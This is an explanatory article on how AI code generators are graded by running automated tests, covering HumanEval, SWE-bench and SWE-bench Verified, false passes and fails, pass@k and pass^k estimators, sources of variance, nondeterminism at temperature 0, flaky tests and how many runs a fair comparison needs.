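# Automated tests as a way to evaluate AI code generators, and how far the method carries to other fields

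## How a generated program is graded by running it

An AI code generator takes a request in ordinary language and writes a program or changes an existing one. Researchers measure how well it does this with a benchmark, a fixed collection of programming problems, each with automatic tests that run the submitted program and check whether it works. The main score is usually the share of problems the generator solves. The method comes from software development, where programmers write small test programs to check their own code. It has been the main way to compare code generators since about 2021.

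Each problem in a benchmark, called a *task*, consists of a written statement, a starting environment (the files, language version and libraries the program must work with) and a *test suite*, a set of automatic checks that a submission must all pass. Each check runs the program on some input and compares the result with the correct one, which is supplied by a *test oracle*, such as an answer stored in advance or a reference program that computes it. Some software has no convenient oracle, so testers use substitutes. A separate program, the *harness*, sets up the environment, inserts the submission, runs the tests and records whether the submission passed. Benchmark builders normally keep the grading tests from the generator, so these are called *hidden tests*.

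A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each at random from candidates weighted by probability. The same request can therefore produce a correct program one time and an incorrect one the next. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) measured the probability that a single program from Codex, an early OpenAI code generator, would pass the tests. It was 0.9 for a task about adding 1 to every number in a list, 0.17 for one about adding up the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 for one about scrambling text in groups of three letters. One attempt at one task is a *trial*, and its result applies only to that program. To evaluate the generator, researchers run many trials and compute a rate such as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k trials passes.

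### Comparing text, or running the program

Before they began running generated programs, many researchers compared them as text with a reference solution. They either required an exact match or used BLEU, a machine translation score that counts the short runs of words a candidate shares with the reference. Comparing text is easy because it requires no tests, no execution environment, and no running of untrusted code.

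It also measures the wrong thing. Suppose the task is to add 1 to every number in a list `l`, and the reference solution is the first line below.

```
return [i + 1 for i in l]
return [i - 1 for i in l]
return list(map(lambda x: x + 1, l))
```

The second line differs from the reference by one character and gives a wrong answer for every non-empty list. The third looks quite different from the reference but is correct, yet BLEU ranks it below the second. Any programming problem has a vast number of correct solutions, which differ in their variable names, order of steps or whole approach, and a text score is high only for those that resemble the reference.

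To check how much this matters in practice, Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores for Codex's samples against the reference solutions and plotted the scores of right and wrong programs separately for each task. The two distributions overlapped so heavily that no BLEU cut-off could have separated them, and wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, found a similar problem with APPS, their benchmark of 10,000 problems from programming-contest and practice websites. BLEU sometimes went down as the share of correct programs went up.

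As a further argument for running the code, Chen and colleagues noted that human developers judge code this way. Few teams write all their tests before the program, but most will not accept new code until it passes tests.

### A HumanEval task, 2021

HumanEval, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues built for Codex, is obsolete as a measure of leading generators, but it shows the method on a small scale. It has 164 problems, with an average of 7.7 tests each. The team wrote all the problems by hand because Codex had been trained on much of the public code on GitHub, the main website where programmers store and share their work, and that code already contained solutions to many published exercises.

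The list problem above is one of the 164. Its prompt consists of the opening line of a Python function named `incr_list`, a sentence stating what the function should return, and two worked examples, the shorter of which turns [1, 2, 3] into [2, 3, 4]. Codex continues the text from there. It would otherwise go on to write more functions, so the sampling software stops it as soon as it begins a new function, a class or a print statement. The text generated before that point is the submission. In the successful sample that Chen and colleagues print, the submission is a single line, the same as the first line of the example above.

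The harness joins the submission to the opening line to form a complete function, then runs it against the tests. A test for this task could call `incr_list` on [3, 2, 1] and compare the result with the stored answer, or oracle, [4, 3, 2]. The submission passes if every result matches. It fails if it returns a wrong value or crashes on any test, or if it exceeds the time limit. Harnesses set a limit because some programs never finish; Chen and colleagues allowed three seconds when they tried Codex on APPS.

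The generated program runs inside a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where it cannot damage the host computer. This is necessary because generated code is often wrong in unpredictable ways, and the generator learned from public code, which includes some malicious programs. Chen and colleagues used gVisor, software that gives the program an imitation of the host computer's resources, and firewall rules that blocked all network connections except those needed to control the experiment.

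With one sample per problem, the largest Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval. GPT-3, a general language model without Codex's extra training on code, solved none.

### A SWE-bench task

A HumanEval solution is a few lines long and depends on nothing else. Most professional programmers spend their time on large existing programs, and Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the *SWE-bench* benchmark from GitHub records of such work. A project keeps its code there in a *repository*. A user who finds a bug or wants a feature files an *issue*. A developer who has a solution submits a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. A careful developer includes new tests with the changes.

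Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files, which left 11,407 candidates. They then ran each candidate's tests without the fix and with it. A candidate stayed in only if everything installed and ran properly and at least one test changed from fail to pass. The final benchmark has 2,294 tasks.

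Each pull request's changes to test files become the hidden tests, and its remaining changes become the *gold patch*, the human-written solution. A patch is a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. The gold patch is used to show that the task has a solution the tests accept, not for text comparison with the generator's patch. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, recommends confirming that such a solution exists for every task. Running the tests before and after applying the gold patch also sorts them into two groups. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is in, so they check that the problem is gone. *Pass-to-pass* tests, which programmers call regression tests, pass both before and after, so they check that the fix has broken nothing else.

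One task comes from Sphinx, a program that produces documentation from comments in source code. In the issue, a user complains that a Sphinx extension formats the section "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting is on, and points to the code that is probably responsible. The generator gets this text and the repository as it stood before the fix. For one trial Jimenez and colleagues used SWE-Llama, a model they had trained for such work, and put the issue and the full text of the relevant files into one prompt of 1,558 lines. SWE-Llama answered with a patch. Grading a patch goes like this:

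1. The harness resets the repository to the version from which the original pull request started.
2. It activates an environment with the right Python version and libraries for that release, and installs the project.
3. It adds the hidden tests and then applies the generator's patch. If the patch does not apply, the harness tries to repair its formatting and applies it again. A second failure means a score of zero.
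4. It runs the test files and reads from the log which tests passed.
5. It looks up every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test in that log. A test that does not appear there counts as failed.

SWE-Llama changed the right function, but its version formatted the section as if the setting were always on. In the gold patch, the function checks the setting before formatting the section. SWE-Llama's patch failed a test that generates documentation with the setting off and compares it with the expected text.

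The best generator in the 2023 paper, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks when a simple search tool picked the files to show it. Today, software around the model, called the *scaffold*, lets it open files, run commands, read the errors and try again before it submits anything. (Anthropic notes that engineers also call this an "agent harness", which is different from the harness that does the grading.) *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software company Tessl, lists results for one model, Claude Opus 4.6, on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The model solved between 58.0% and 79.8% of the tasks depending on the scaffold, so a benchmark score measures the model and scaffold together.

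### Why one failed test is enough

Both benchmarks give credit only to a submission that passes every test in its suite. A program that fails one test out of fifty scores zero, just as an empty file would. This can look wasteful, because a score based on the share of tests passed would give more information from each trial.

If the grade were the share of tests passed, a generator could score highly without fixing the bug. The median SWE-bench task has 1 fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. On a task with those numbers, a generator that changed nothing would pass 51 of 52 tests and score 98%.

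Hendrycks and colleagues reported both the share of tests passed and the share of problems solved for APPS, and the two can differ widely. GPT-Neo, the strongest model they tested, passed 14.7% of the tests on introductory problems but solved only 3.9% of the problems. On the hardest problems, a version of GPT-2 passed 5% of the tests and solved none of the problems. Some of that partial credit is probably luck. Some APPS problems ask only for YES or NO, so a program that always prints NO passes every test whose answer is NO. Chen and colleagues chose not to use the share of tests passed when they ran Codex on APPS. They thought Hendrycks and colleagues had included it only to get a steadier number while the rate of full solutions was close to zero.

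Under the strict rule, a single unfair test is enough to fail a correct program. Adding tests makes wrong programs less likely to pass, but it also makes correct programs more likely to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 52 tests had a 1% chance of rejecting a correct program, independently of the others. About 41% of correct programs would then fail.

### False passes and false fails

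The harness reports whether a program passed its tests, which may differ from whether the program does what the task required.

| | Passes every test | Fails at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| Does what the task asks | Correct pass | **False fail** |
| Does not do what the task asks | **False pass** | Correct fail |

Many papers call a false pass a false positive and a false fail a false negative. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, attribute false positives to tests that cover too little. They attribute false negatives to tests that are too specific, such as those that check the exact wording of an error message, and to tests of behaviour that no one would expect from the instructions or the existing code.

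A false-pass rate can be the share of wrong programs that pass the tests or the share of passing programs that are wrong, and an early hand check shows how much the two can differ. APPS has 890 test problems with only two tests each. GPT-Neo passed both tests on 12 of them, and when Hendrycks and colleagues read those 12 programs, they found that 8 were wrong. They divided the 8 by the 886 problems on which GPT-Neo had written a wrong program, and reported a false-pass rate below 1%. As a share of the 12 passes, however, two thirds of the credited solutions were wrong. The first rate describes the tests, while the second describes how far to believe a pass and also depends on the generator, since a weak generator writes so many wrong programs that the few the tests miss can outnumber its correct ones.

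Both kinds of error occur because a test suite only partially specifies what was asked. The `incr_list` task covers every list of numbers, of which there are infinitely many, but its suite tries only a handful. A program that stored the right answers for that handful and returned nonsense for all other lists would pass. A *coverage gap* is behaviour that the task requires but no test checks. More tests can narrow the gap, but for nearly any useful program no finite set of examples will close it.

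A test suite can also check for requirements that the task description doesn't mention. In one SWE-bench task, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user points out that an option named `copy` has no effect and asks whether this is a mistake. An obvious fix is to make the option work, but after discussion in the pull request the developers decided to retire it, and the hidden test checks for the exact wording of the warning they added. The generator sees neither the discussion nor the test, so it could do everything the issue suggests and still fail.

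### Screening SWE-bench by hand

The scikit-learn example comes from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which describes an attempt to find and remove such tasks. OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team and 93 developers experienced in Python, who examined 1,699 tasks chosen at random from the 2,294. Each developer first had to pass a trial exercise based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled.

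Three developers separately gave each task two main severity scores from 0 to 3, one for vagueness in the issue and one for fail-to-pass tests that would reject valid solutions. OpenAI took the highest of the three developers' scores for each problem and discarded the task if either was 2 or more, or if any developer had noted another major problem. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. In total, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that this figure overstates the share of truly broken tasks, because one developer's objection was enough to remove a task.

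About 540 tasks remained. OpenAI included as many as it could of the tasks that would take a developer more than an hour, then chose the rest at random to make up the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. The set still leans towards small tasks. The developers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

One task with no recorded problems concerns SymPy, a library for algebra. In the issue, a user shows that the function `kernS` crashes on the expression (2\*x)/(x-1). The fail-to-pass test calls `kernS` on that expression and checks that it returns the right formula, so any correct fix will pass, however it is implemented.

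With its best-performing scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-4o resolved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Part of the rise could reflect an easier mix of tasks, so OpenAI also compared results among tasks of similar difficulty, and scores still rose. This supports the suspicion that generators had been failing some tasks in the original benchmark that they had no fair chance to solve. The comparison doesn't show how large that effect was, because a clearly written issue is also easier to work on than a vague one that would take a developer equally long.

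The screening mostly looked for correct programs that fail the tests, and both scored questions are about this error. Developers who noticed that a wrong program could pass had only a free-text box to report it in.

For about a year and a half, SWE-bench Verified was a standard figure in announcements of new models. OpenAI stopped reporting it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), after an audit found defective tests among the surviving tasks and evidence that generators had seen some of the solutions in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after judging about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks to be broken. It attributed much of the problem to the source of the tasks, because developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular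 change, and such tests are a poor standard for judging other solutions to the same problem.

Some newer benchmarks therefore don't use existing pull requests. DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, has 113 tasks that its makers wrote from scratch for 91 active projects and never contributed back to them. According to the research group Epoch AI, hand-written checks grade each task by the program's observable behavior. For FrontierCode, from the company Cognition, maintainers of open-source projects wrote 150 tasks. Cognition says they spent more than 40 hours on each. Part of that time went to submitting deliberately wrong solutions to see whether they would pass, and unusual correct ones to see whether they would fail.

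## Scoring a generator whose answers vary

Because a generator's output varies, its score estimates a probability from a limited number of trials. The most common score is pass@1, the probability that a single trial passes. Researchers also report pass@k for larger values of k, and pass^k, the probability that all k trials at a task pass.

### Estimating pass@k

The direct way to measure pass@5 is to run five trials per task and record whether any passed. Each task then contributes only a 0 or a 1, so the score can change a lot from one evaluation to the next. To get a steadier score, Chen and colleagues ran 200 trials per task, more than any k they reported, and averaged the pass-or-fail result over every possible group of k trials.

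Suppose that c of n trials passed. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k trials from the n, where C(n, k) is the binomial coefficient "n choose k". A group contains no pass only if all its members come from the n − c failures, and there are C(n − c, k) such groups. The estimate is the share of groups with at least one pass:

```
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

With 10 trials, 3 passes and k = 5, there are 252 possible groups of five trials. Of these, 21 contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@k is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917. Each group is a fair sample of what k new trials would do, so the estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repeated evaluations approaches the true pass@k. The benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over all its tasks.

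One shortcut is to treat the observed pass rate, c/n, as the true probability and compute 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. For the same results, this gives 1 − 0.7^5, or 0.832. The shortcut is equivalent to picking five of the ten trials with replacement, so the same failure can be picked twice, whereas five new trials would be five separate chances to succeed.

A smaller case shows the bias exactly. Suppose a generator passes a task half the time, so its true pass@2 is 0.75, and a researcher runs it twice. A quarter of the time neither run passes, half the time one does, and a quarter of the time both do. The group-counting formula gives 0, 1 and 1 in these cases, which averages to 0.75. The shortcut gives 0, 0.75 and 1, which averages to 0.625. The bias arises because (1 − x)^k curves upwards, so an observed pass rate that is too low raises the estimated chance of total failure by more than a rate that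 is too high by the same amount lowers it. With k fixed, the bias shrinks as n grows.

Neither formula can distinguish a task the generator never solves from one it rarely solves. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that when no trial passes, the estimate is zero whatever the true probability of success. A generator with a 10% chance of solving a task will fail five trials in a row 59% of the time.

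The n in the formula counts trials. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluation code that uses the number of test cases instead. If one submission passes 4 of its 10 tests, the formula with n = 10 and c = 4 gives a "pass@5" of 0.976. A submission that passes 2 of 5 tests gets 1.000. Both submissions failed, so each should count as one trial with no passes. Test cases are different checks on the same program, not independent attempts to write it. Jiang and colleagues found the mistake inflated scores by 0.85 to 0.97, but they used simulated agents, so these figures don't show how far any published score is off.

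### Two generators with the same pass@1

The estimate of pass^k follows from the same counting. It is the share of groups in which every trial passed:

```
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

With 10 trials, 3 passes and k = 2, the estimate is 3/45, or about 0.067. The corresponding shortcut, (c/n)^k, gives 0.09 and is too high on average.

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) compare two imaginary models in *Beyond Pass@k* (not the paper by Jiang and colleagues) to show why one number is not enough. A steady generator always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while an erratic one has a 50% chance of solving any task.

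| | Steady generator | Erratic generator |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1: does one attempt work? | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| pass@5: does at least one of five attempts work? | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| pass^5: do all five attempts work? | 0.50 | 0.03 |

Retrying is useless with the steady generator, but its user can learn which tasks to give it. Five attempts by the erratic generator will nearly always include a correct program, but that helps only a user who can tell which program is correct. The table also shows why the formulas have to be applied task by task. Both generators have an overall pass rate of 50%, and putting that figure into the pass@5 formula would give 0.97 for both, which is wrong for the steady one.

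Milletarì and Kundu found a difference of this kind when they compared a Qwen model before and after further training by reinforcement learning. On 507 tasks from five simulated businesses, the training raised pass@1 by 4 to 15 percentage points in every business. At k = 5 the two versions no longer differed significantly, and at k = 20 their scores were almost equal. This fits the idea that training mainly made the model succeed more often at tasks it could already solve occasionally.

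### Chance outcomes and the choice of tasks

A benchmark score can be wrong for two reasons. The trials may have gone unusually well or badly, and the tasks may be easier or harder than other tasks of the same kind. Let p be the probability that a trial at a given task passes, which varies from task to task. For a benchmark with M tasks and n trials at each, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula equivalent to this one for the variance of the average score:

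```
variance = Var(p) / M  +  E[p(1 − p)] / (n × M)
```

The first term is the error from the choice of tasks, where Var(p) measures how widely the success probabilities differ between tasks. The second term is the error from chance outcomes. The variance of a single trial is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.5 and zero when the result is certain. E[p(1 − p)] is the average of this variance over tasks. More tasks reduce both terms, while more trials per task reduce only the second. The square root of the total variance is the *standard error*, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score.

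All the variance is in the first term for the steady generator and in the second term for the erratic one. With 500 tasks and one trial each, both have a standard error of 2.2 points, so a single run cannot show whether a generator is steady or erratic. With 20 trials per task, the erratic generator's standard error falls to 0.5 points, while the steady generator's stays at 2.2.

Real generators fall somewhere in between. Miller works through a case in which success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so Var(p) is 1/12 and E[p(1 − p)] is 1/6. Running two trials per task instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, and running four cuts it by half. No number of trials can cut it by more than two thirds.

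Whether the first term matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving test whose questions are all published in advance. Anyone interested only in performance on those exact questions can ignore the error from choosing them. Most people who read a coding benchmark want to know about programming tasks in general, so repeated runs on the same tasks miss part of the error that matters to them.

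It is easy to understate the uncertainty in an average score by treating every trial as a new task. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 trials of each of 20 tasks and got an average score of 0.48. Treating the 400 results as 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of 0.025, about a third of the correct value, 0.073.

Even the correct value holds only if the tasks are independent draws from a larger collection. When questions come in related groups, the true error can be larger still. Miller found the true error was about three times as large on DROP, a reading test with several questions on each passage. SWE-bench takes all its tasks from 12 projects, so it may have the same problem.

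### Ten runs on SWE-bench Verified

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, February 2026) reports a large measurement of the error from chance outcomes. It tested three models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified: Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, which is Qwen3-32B with further training for coding (unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark); and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from the French company Mistral. Each model worked both in nano-agent, a minimal scaffold that the team wrote, and in R2E-Gym, the scaffold that DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it. The team ran every combination of model and scaffold at the sampling temperature the model's developers recommended and again at temperature 0.

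Three models, two scaffolds and two temperatures make twelve configurations. Ten runs of each over 500 tasks give 60,000 trials, which the paper calls trajectories. Parts of the paper mention only six configurations, but its results list twelve, and only twelve gives the stated total.

The best and worst of each configuration's ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% at its recommended temperature. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. A developer who ran an old and a new version once each could easily see a gain of two or three points even if the new version was no better.

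DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. A steady generator with the same pass@1 would have scored 34.4% on all three, while one with a 34.4% chance at every task would have had a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of about 0.5%. DeepSWE-preview was between the two, and in five attempts it would be expected to solve 15.5% of the tasks every time, fail 47.1% every time and get mixed results on the other 37.4%. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

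Retries helped most for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym, where pass@5 at temperature 0 was 24.9 points above pass@1. The paper's introduction calls this the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance, but the gap between pass@5 and pass^5 is wider, at 37.4 points for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym.

Because every run used the same 500 tasks, the spread between runs does not include the error from the choice of tasks. That error can be roughly estimated with the variance formula. For a score of 34.4%, the total variance per task is 0.344 × 0.656, or 0.226. A standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs accounts for about half of that. The other half comes from differences between tasks and adds a standard error of about 1.5 points, which more runs would not remove.

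Newer models vary too. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of 32 web applications, reports three runs each for several of them. The grades of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 differed by 0.001, while each model's grade had a standard deviation of about 0.025 between runs. Claude Fable 5 had a much smaller standard deviation of 0.004, although three runs are too few to measure a standard deviation well.

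Wang recommends measuring this noise by calculating the variance of the results within each task and averaging it over all the tasks. This works because trials at different tasks are independent, and it is far more precise than comparing the totals of a few runs, while using the same data.

### Why temperature 0 does not remove the variation

The temperature setting controls how strongly a model favours its most probable tokens. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so the same request should always produce the same program, but in practice the programs often differ.

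*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the problem to rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes requests from several users in a batch, and to keep the chips busy, its software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. The same request therefore produces slightly different numbers at different times, and when two tokens are almost equally probable, the difference can change which one ranks higher. Engineers can write the calculations so that the order doesn't depend on the batch size, but this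 usually makes them slower.

A single different token can change whether a model solves a task. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two trials by Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on a task from Django, a library for building websites. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then the model wrote that it would "search" for a piece of code in one trial and "check" the source in the other. In the first trial, it looked in a single file, added the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

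Temperature 0 delayed the first difference between two trials. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, they typically diverged at token 56 instead of token 5. But in all six pairings of model and scaffold, the standard deviation of scores between runs was the same at temperature 0 as at higher temperatures.

Even a generator that repeated itself exactly would have an uncertain score, as Miller shows with a set of true-or-false questions. Suppose the model's chance of answering correctly, p, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature 0 it always gives its likelier answer, so it gets half the questions right every time and the other half wrong every time. This removes the random variation between runs, but the variance of p across questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single run at the normal temperature. All the remaining error comes from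 the choice of questions, so extra trials cannot reduce it.

Changing the temperature can also change the score. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. Devstral-2 in the same scaffold scored about the same at both settings. A generator's score at temperature 0 may therefore be a poor estimate of its performance at the settings people use.

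### Flaky tests and unstable environments

Some variation comes from the harness. A *flaky test* can pass on one run and fail on another with the same program. Common causes are tight time limits, tests that interfere with each other, random inputs, and dependence on the date or an outside website. Since a submission must pass every test, one flaky test can cause a correct program to fail.

Suppose a generator always solves a task, but one test fails 2% of the time whatever the code. The generator's pass@1 is then 98%, its pass^5 is 90% and its pass^20 is 67%, so the fault in the test looks like unreliability in the generator. Its pass@5 is almost 100%, so the fault barely shows in that score. Benchmark builders can find such tests by running the gold patch through the harness many times. The program stays the same, so any change in the verdict must come from the tests or the environment.

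Scores also depend on the computer that runs the trial, especially when the generator has to install software and run long commands. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. The gap between leading entries is often smaller. Averaging over more runs on one setup would not remove this effect, because all the runs share the same limits. For version 4.0, the makers of Terminal-Bench ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources and then chose limits that did not affect the scores. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

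An environment can also change after release, when outside software it depends on is updated. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, list this among the defects that build up in benchmarks, along with overly specific instructions and weak tests. They found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed their ranking.

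### How many runs a comparison needs

The *statistical power* of a comparison is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Researchers often aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level, which means that a comparison of two equal generators would wrongly show a difference only 5% of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs this takes. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference, each generator needs about

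```
2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)²
```

runs. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the power. The table uses the lowest, median and highest values of σ that they observed.

| True gain | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. At the median σ, detecting a gain of one point on SWE-bench Verified would take 36 runs of each generator, or 36,000 trials in total. Few evaluations do nearly that many runs. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1 requires at least five trials per task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026). The calculation accounts only for chance in the outcomes, so it shows whether one generator is better on these 500 tasks. A claim about programming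 in general needs a wider margin.

Comparing the generators task by task makes better use of the same trials. The same tasks are usually hard for both generators, so subtracting one result from the other cancels much of the error from the choice of tasks. Wang estimated the effect for models that score about 50% on HumanEval. A researcher comparing two overall scores would need a gap of about 11 points for statistical significance. A task-by-task comparison reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many trials per task reduces it to between 2 and 4.

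Wang found that, as a rule of thumb for published results with one trial per task, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For models that solve about 75% of SWE-bench Verified, that is 1.9 points, so a gap of less than about 4 points could easily be chance.

Many gaps are much smaller. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, examined the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as of July 2026. The top two entries had each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. All of the top ten had solved the same 285 tasks and failed the same 51, so their results differed on only the other 164. Liu and colleagues compared each adjacent pair in the top thirty, using a test based only on the tasks that one entry solved and the other failed. A typical pair disagreed on 61 tasks and differed by one in total,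 like getting 31 heads and 30 tails in 61 coin tosses. None of the 29 differences was statistically significant. On the full SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks and a much wider range of scores, 14 of 23 such differences were significant.

This shows only that the benchmark cannot rank neighbouring entries, which may still differ in quality. Entries further apart were easier to separate. Of the 435 possible pairs in the top thirty, 194 differed significantly, and 41 still did after a correction for the number of comparisons.

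### The case against pass@k at large k

As k grows, 1 − (1 − p)^k approaches 1 for any p above zero. When k is large enough, a task the generator solves once in a thousand attempts counts almost as much as one it solves every time.

A generator can reach a high pass@k by guessing. Dragoi and colleagues tested a small Qwen model on probability problems whose answers in the test set took only 30 different values. After 8,192 attempts per problem, its pass@k reached 100%. Picking one of the 30 values at random on each attempt would give a pass@100 of about 97%. A working program is usually much harder to guess than a number, but the YES-or-NO problems in APPS are easy to guess too. When tests are weak, extra attempts also give wrong programs more chances to pass.

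Researchers have used pass@k at large k to measure the range of problems a model can solve. Several found that reinforcement learning raised a model's pass@1, but that the original model scored higher than the trained one at very large k. They concluded that training had narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Dragoi and colleagues object that the original model's lead may come from its more varied guesses.

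Another objection is that when k is close to n, the groups of k trials overlap almost completely, so averaging over them does little to reduce noise. At k = n the estimate for each task is again either 0 or 1.

### Cover@tau, Bayesian estimates and hierarchical models

Dragoi and colleagues propose *Cover@tau*, the share of tasks that a generator solves with probability at least tau. Cover@0.8, for example, is the share it solves at least 80% of the time. The steady generator scores 50% at every threshold above zero, while the erratic one scores 100% up to a threshold of 0.5 and zero above it.

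Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@tau over all thresholds, with weight k(1 − tau)^(k − 1). For k = 1, every threshold has the same weight. For k = 100, more than 99% of the weight is on thresholds below 0.05, so the score gives almost no information about whether the generator is dependable.

The choice of threshold can change how methods rank. Dragoi and colleagues compared five ways of training the same Qwen model on a set of integration problems. GRPO had the highest pass@1 and solved the most problems at a threshold of 0.2. At 0.8, it solved 48.7% of the problems, while another method, KL-Cov, solved 56.3%.

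Cover@tau needs many trials per task to be accurate. If a generator solves a task 70% of the time, it has a 53% chance of passing at least four of five trials, and Cover@0.8 would then wrongly count the task.

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, prefer a Bayesian estimate, which combines the results with a prior assumption about p. If every value of p is assumed equally likely, the estimate after c passes in n trials is (c + 1)/(n + 2). A task with no passes in five trials gets 1/7 instead of zero. The method also gives a range of plausible values for p. In this example, there is a 95% probability that p is below 0.39. Hariri and colleagues advise against declaring a winner when two generators' ranges overlap.

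The tests covered 11 models and four sets of mathematics competition problems, with up to 80 trials per problem. On one set, the ranking of the models settled after an average of 44 trials with the Bayesian estimate and about 70 with pass@k. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the reference ranking was the Bayesian one after 80 trials, and pass@k measures a different ability. With the paper's starting assumption, the Bayesian method ranks models in the same order as pass@1, so its real advantage is the range it gives around each score. That range covers only chance outcomes on the given problems. With few trials, the starting assumption also has a strong effect, and a generator that failed every task in a single run would get an estimated score of 33%.

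A *hierarchical model* replaces the fixed assumption with one learned from the benchmark. It uses the results on all the tasks to estimate how success probabilities are distributed, and calculates pass@k and pass^k from that distribution. It can estimate both metrics even when k is larger than the number of trials, which the counting formulas cannot do. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) tried this on mathematics and science questions in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*. With 10 trials per question, their estimates of pass^60 differed from the value based on 80 trials by an average of 4.9 points, compared with 12.0 points for the shortcut formula.

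When there are at least k trials, however, the counting formulas are more accurate, and Tironi and colleagues recommend them. A hierarchical model also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. Five trials per task are too few to distinguish a success probability of zero from one in a thousand, yet that difference determines pass@k when k is very large.

### When pass@k is the right measure

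Pass@k is the right measure when the user will make k attempts and can recognise a correct one. Chen and colleagues describe it as the result of taking the best of k samples, chosen by someone who already knows the tests. They had a version of Codex write 100 programs for each HumanEval task, and at least one was correct for 77.5% of the tasks. When they instead picked the program whose tokens the model rated most probable on average, without running the tests, they solved 44.5%. A single attempt solved 37.7%. A programmer who already has a good test suite can hope for a success rate near 77.5%, but one who wants a single suggestion from an autocomplete tool cannot.

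The value of k should match the number of attempts the user would be willing to run. The sampling temperature should suit k, because a higher temperature gives more varied programs. For one small Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. If the generator has to produce a working program every time without supervision, pass^k is more relevant.

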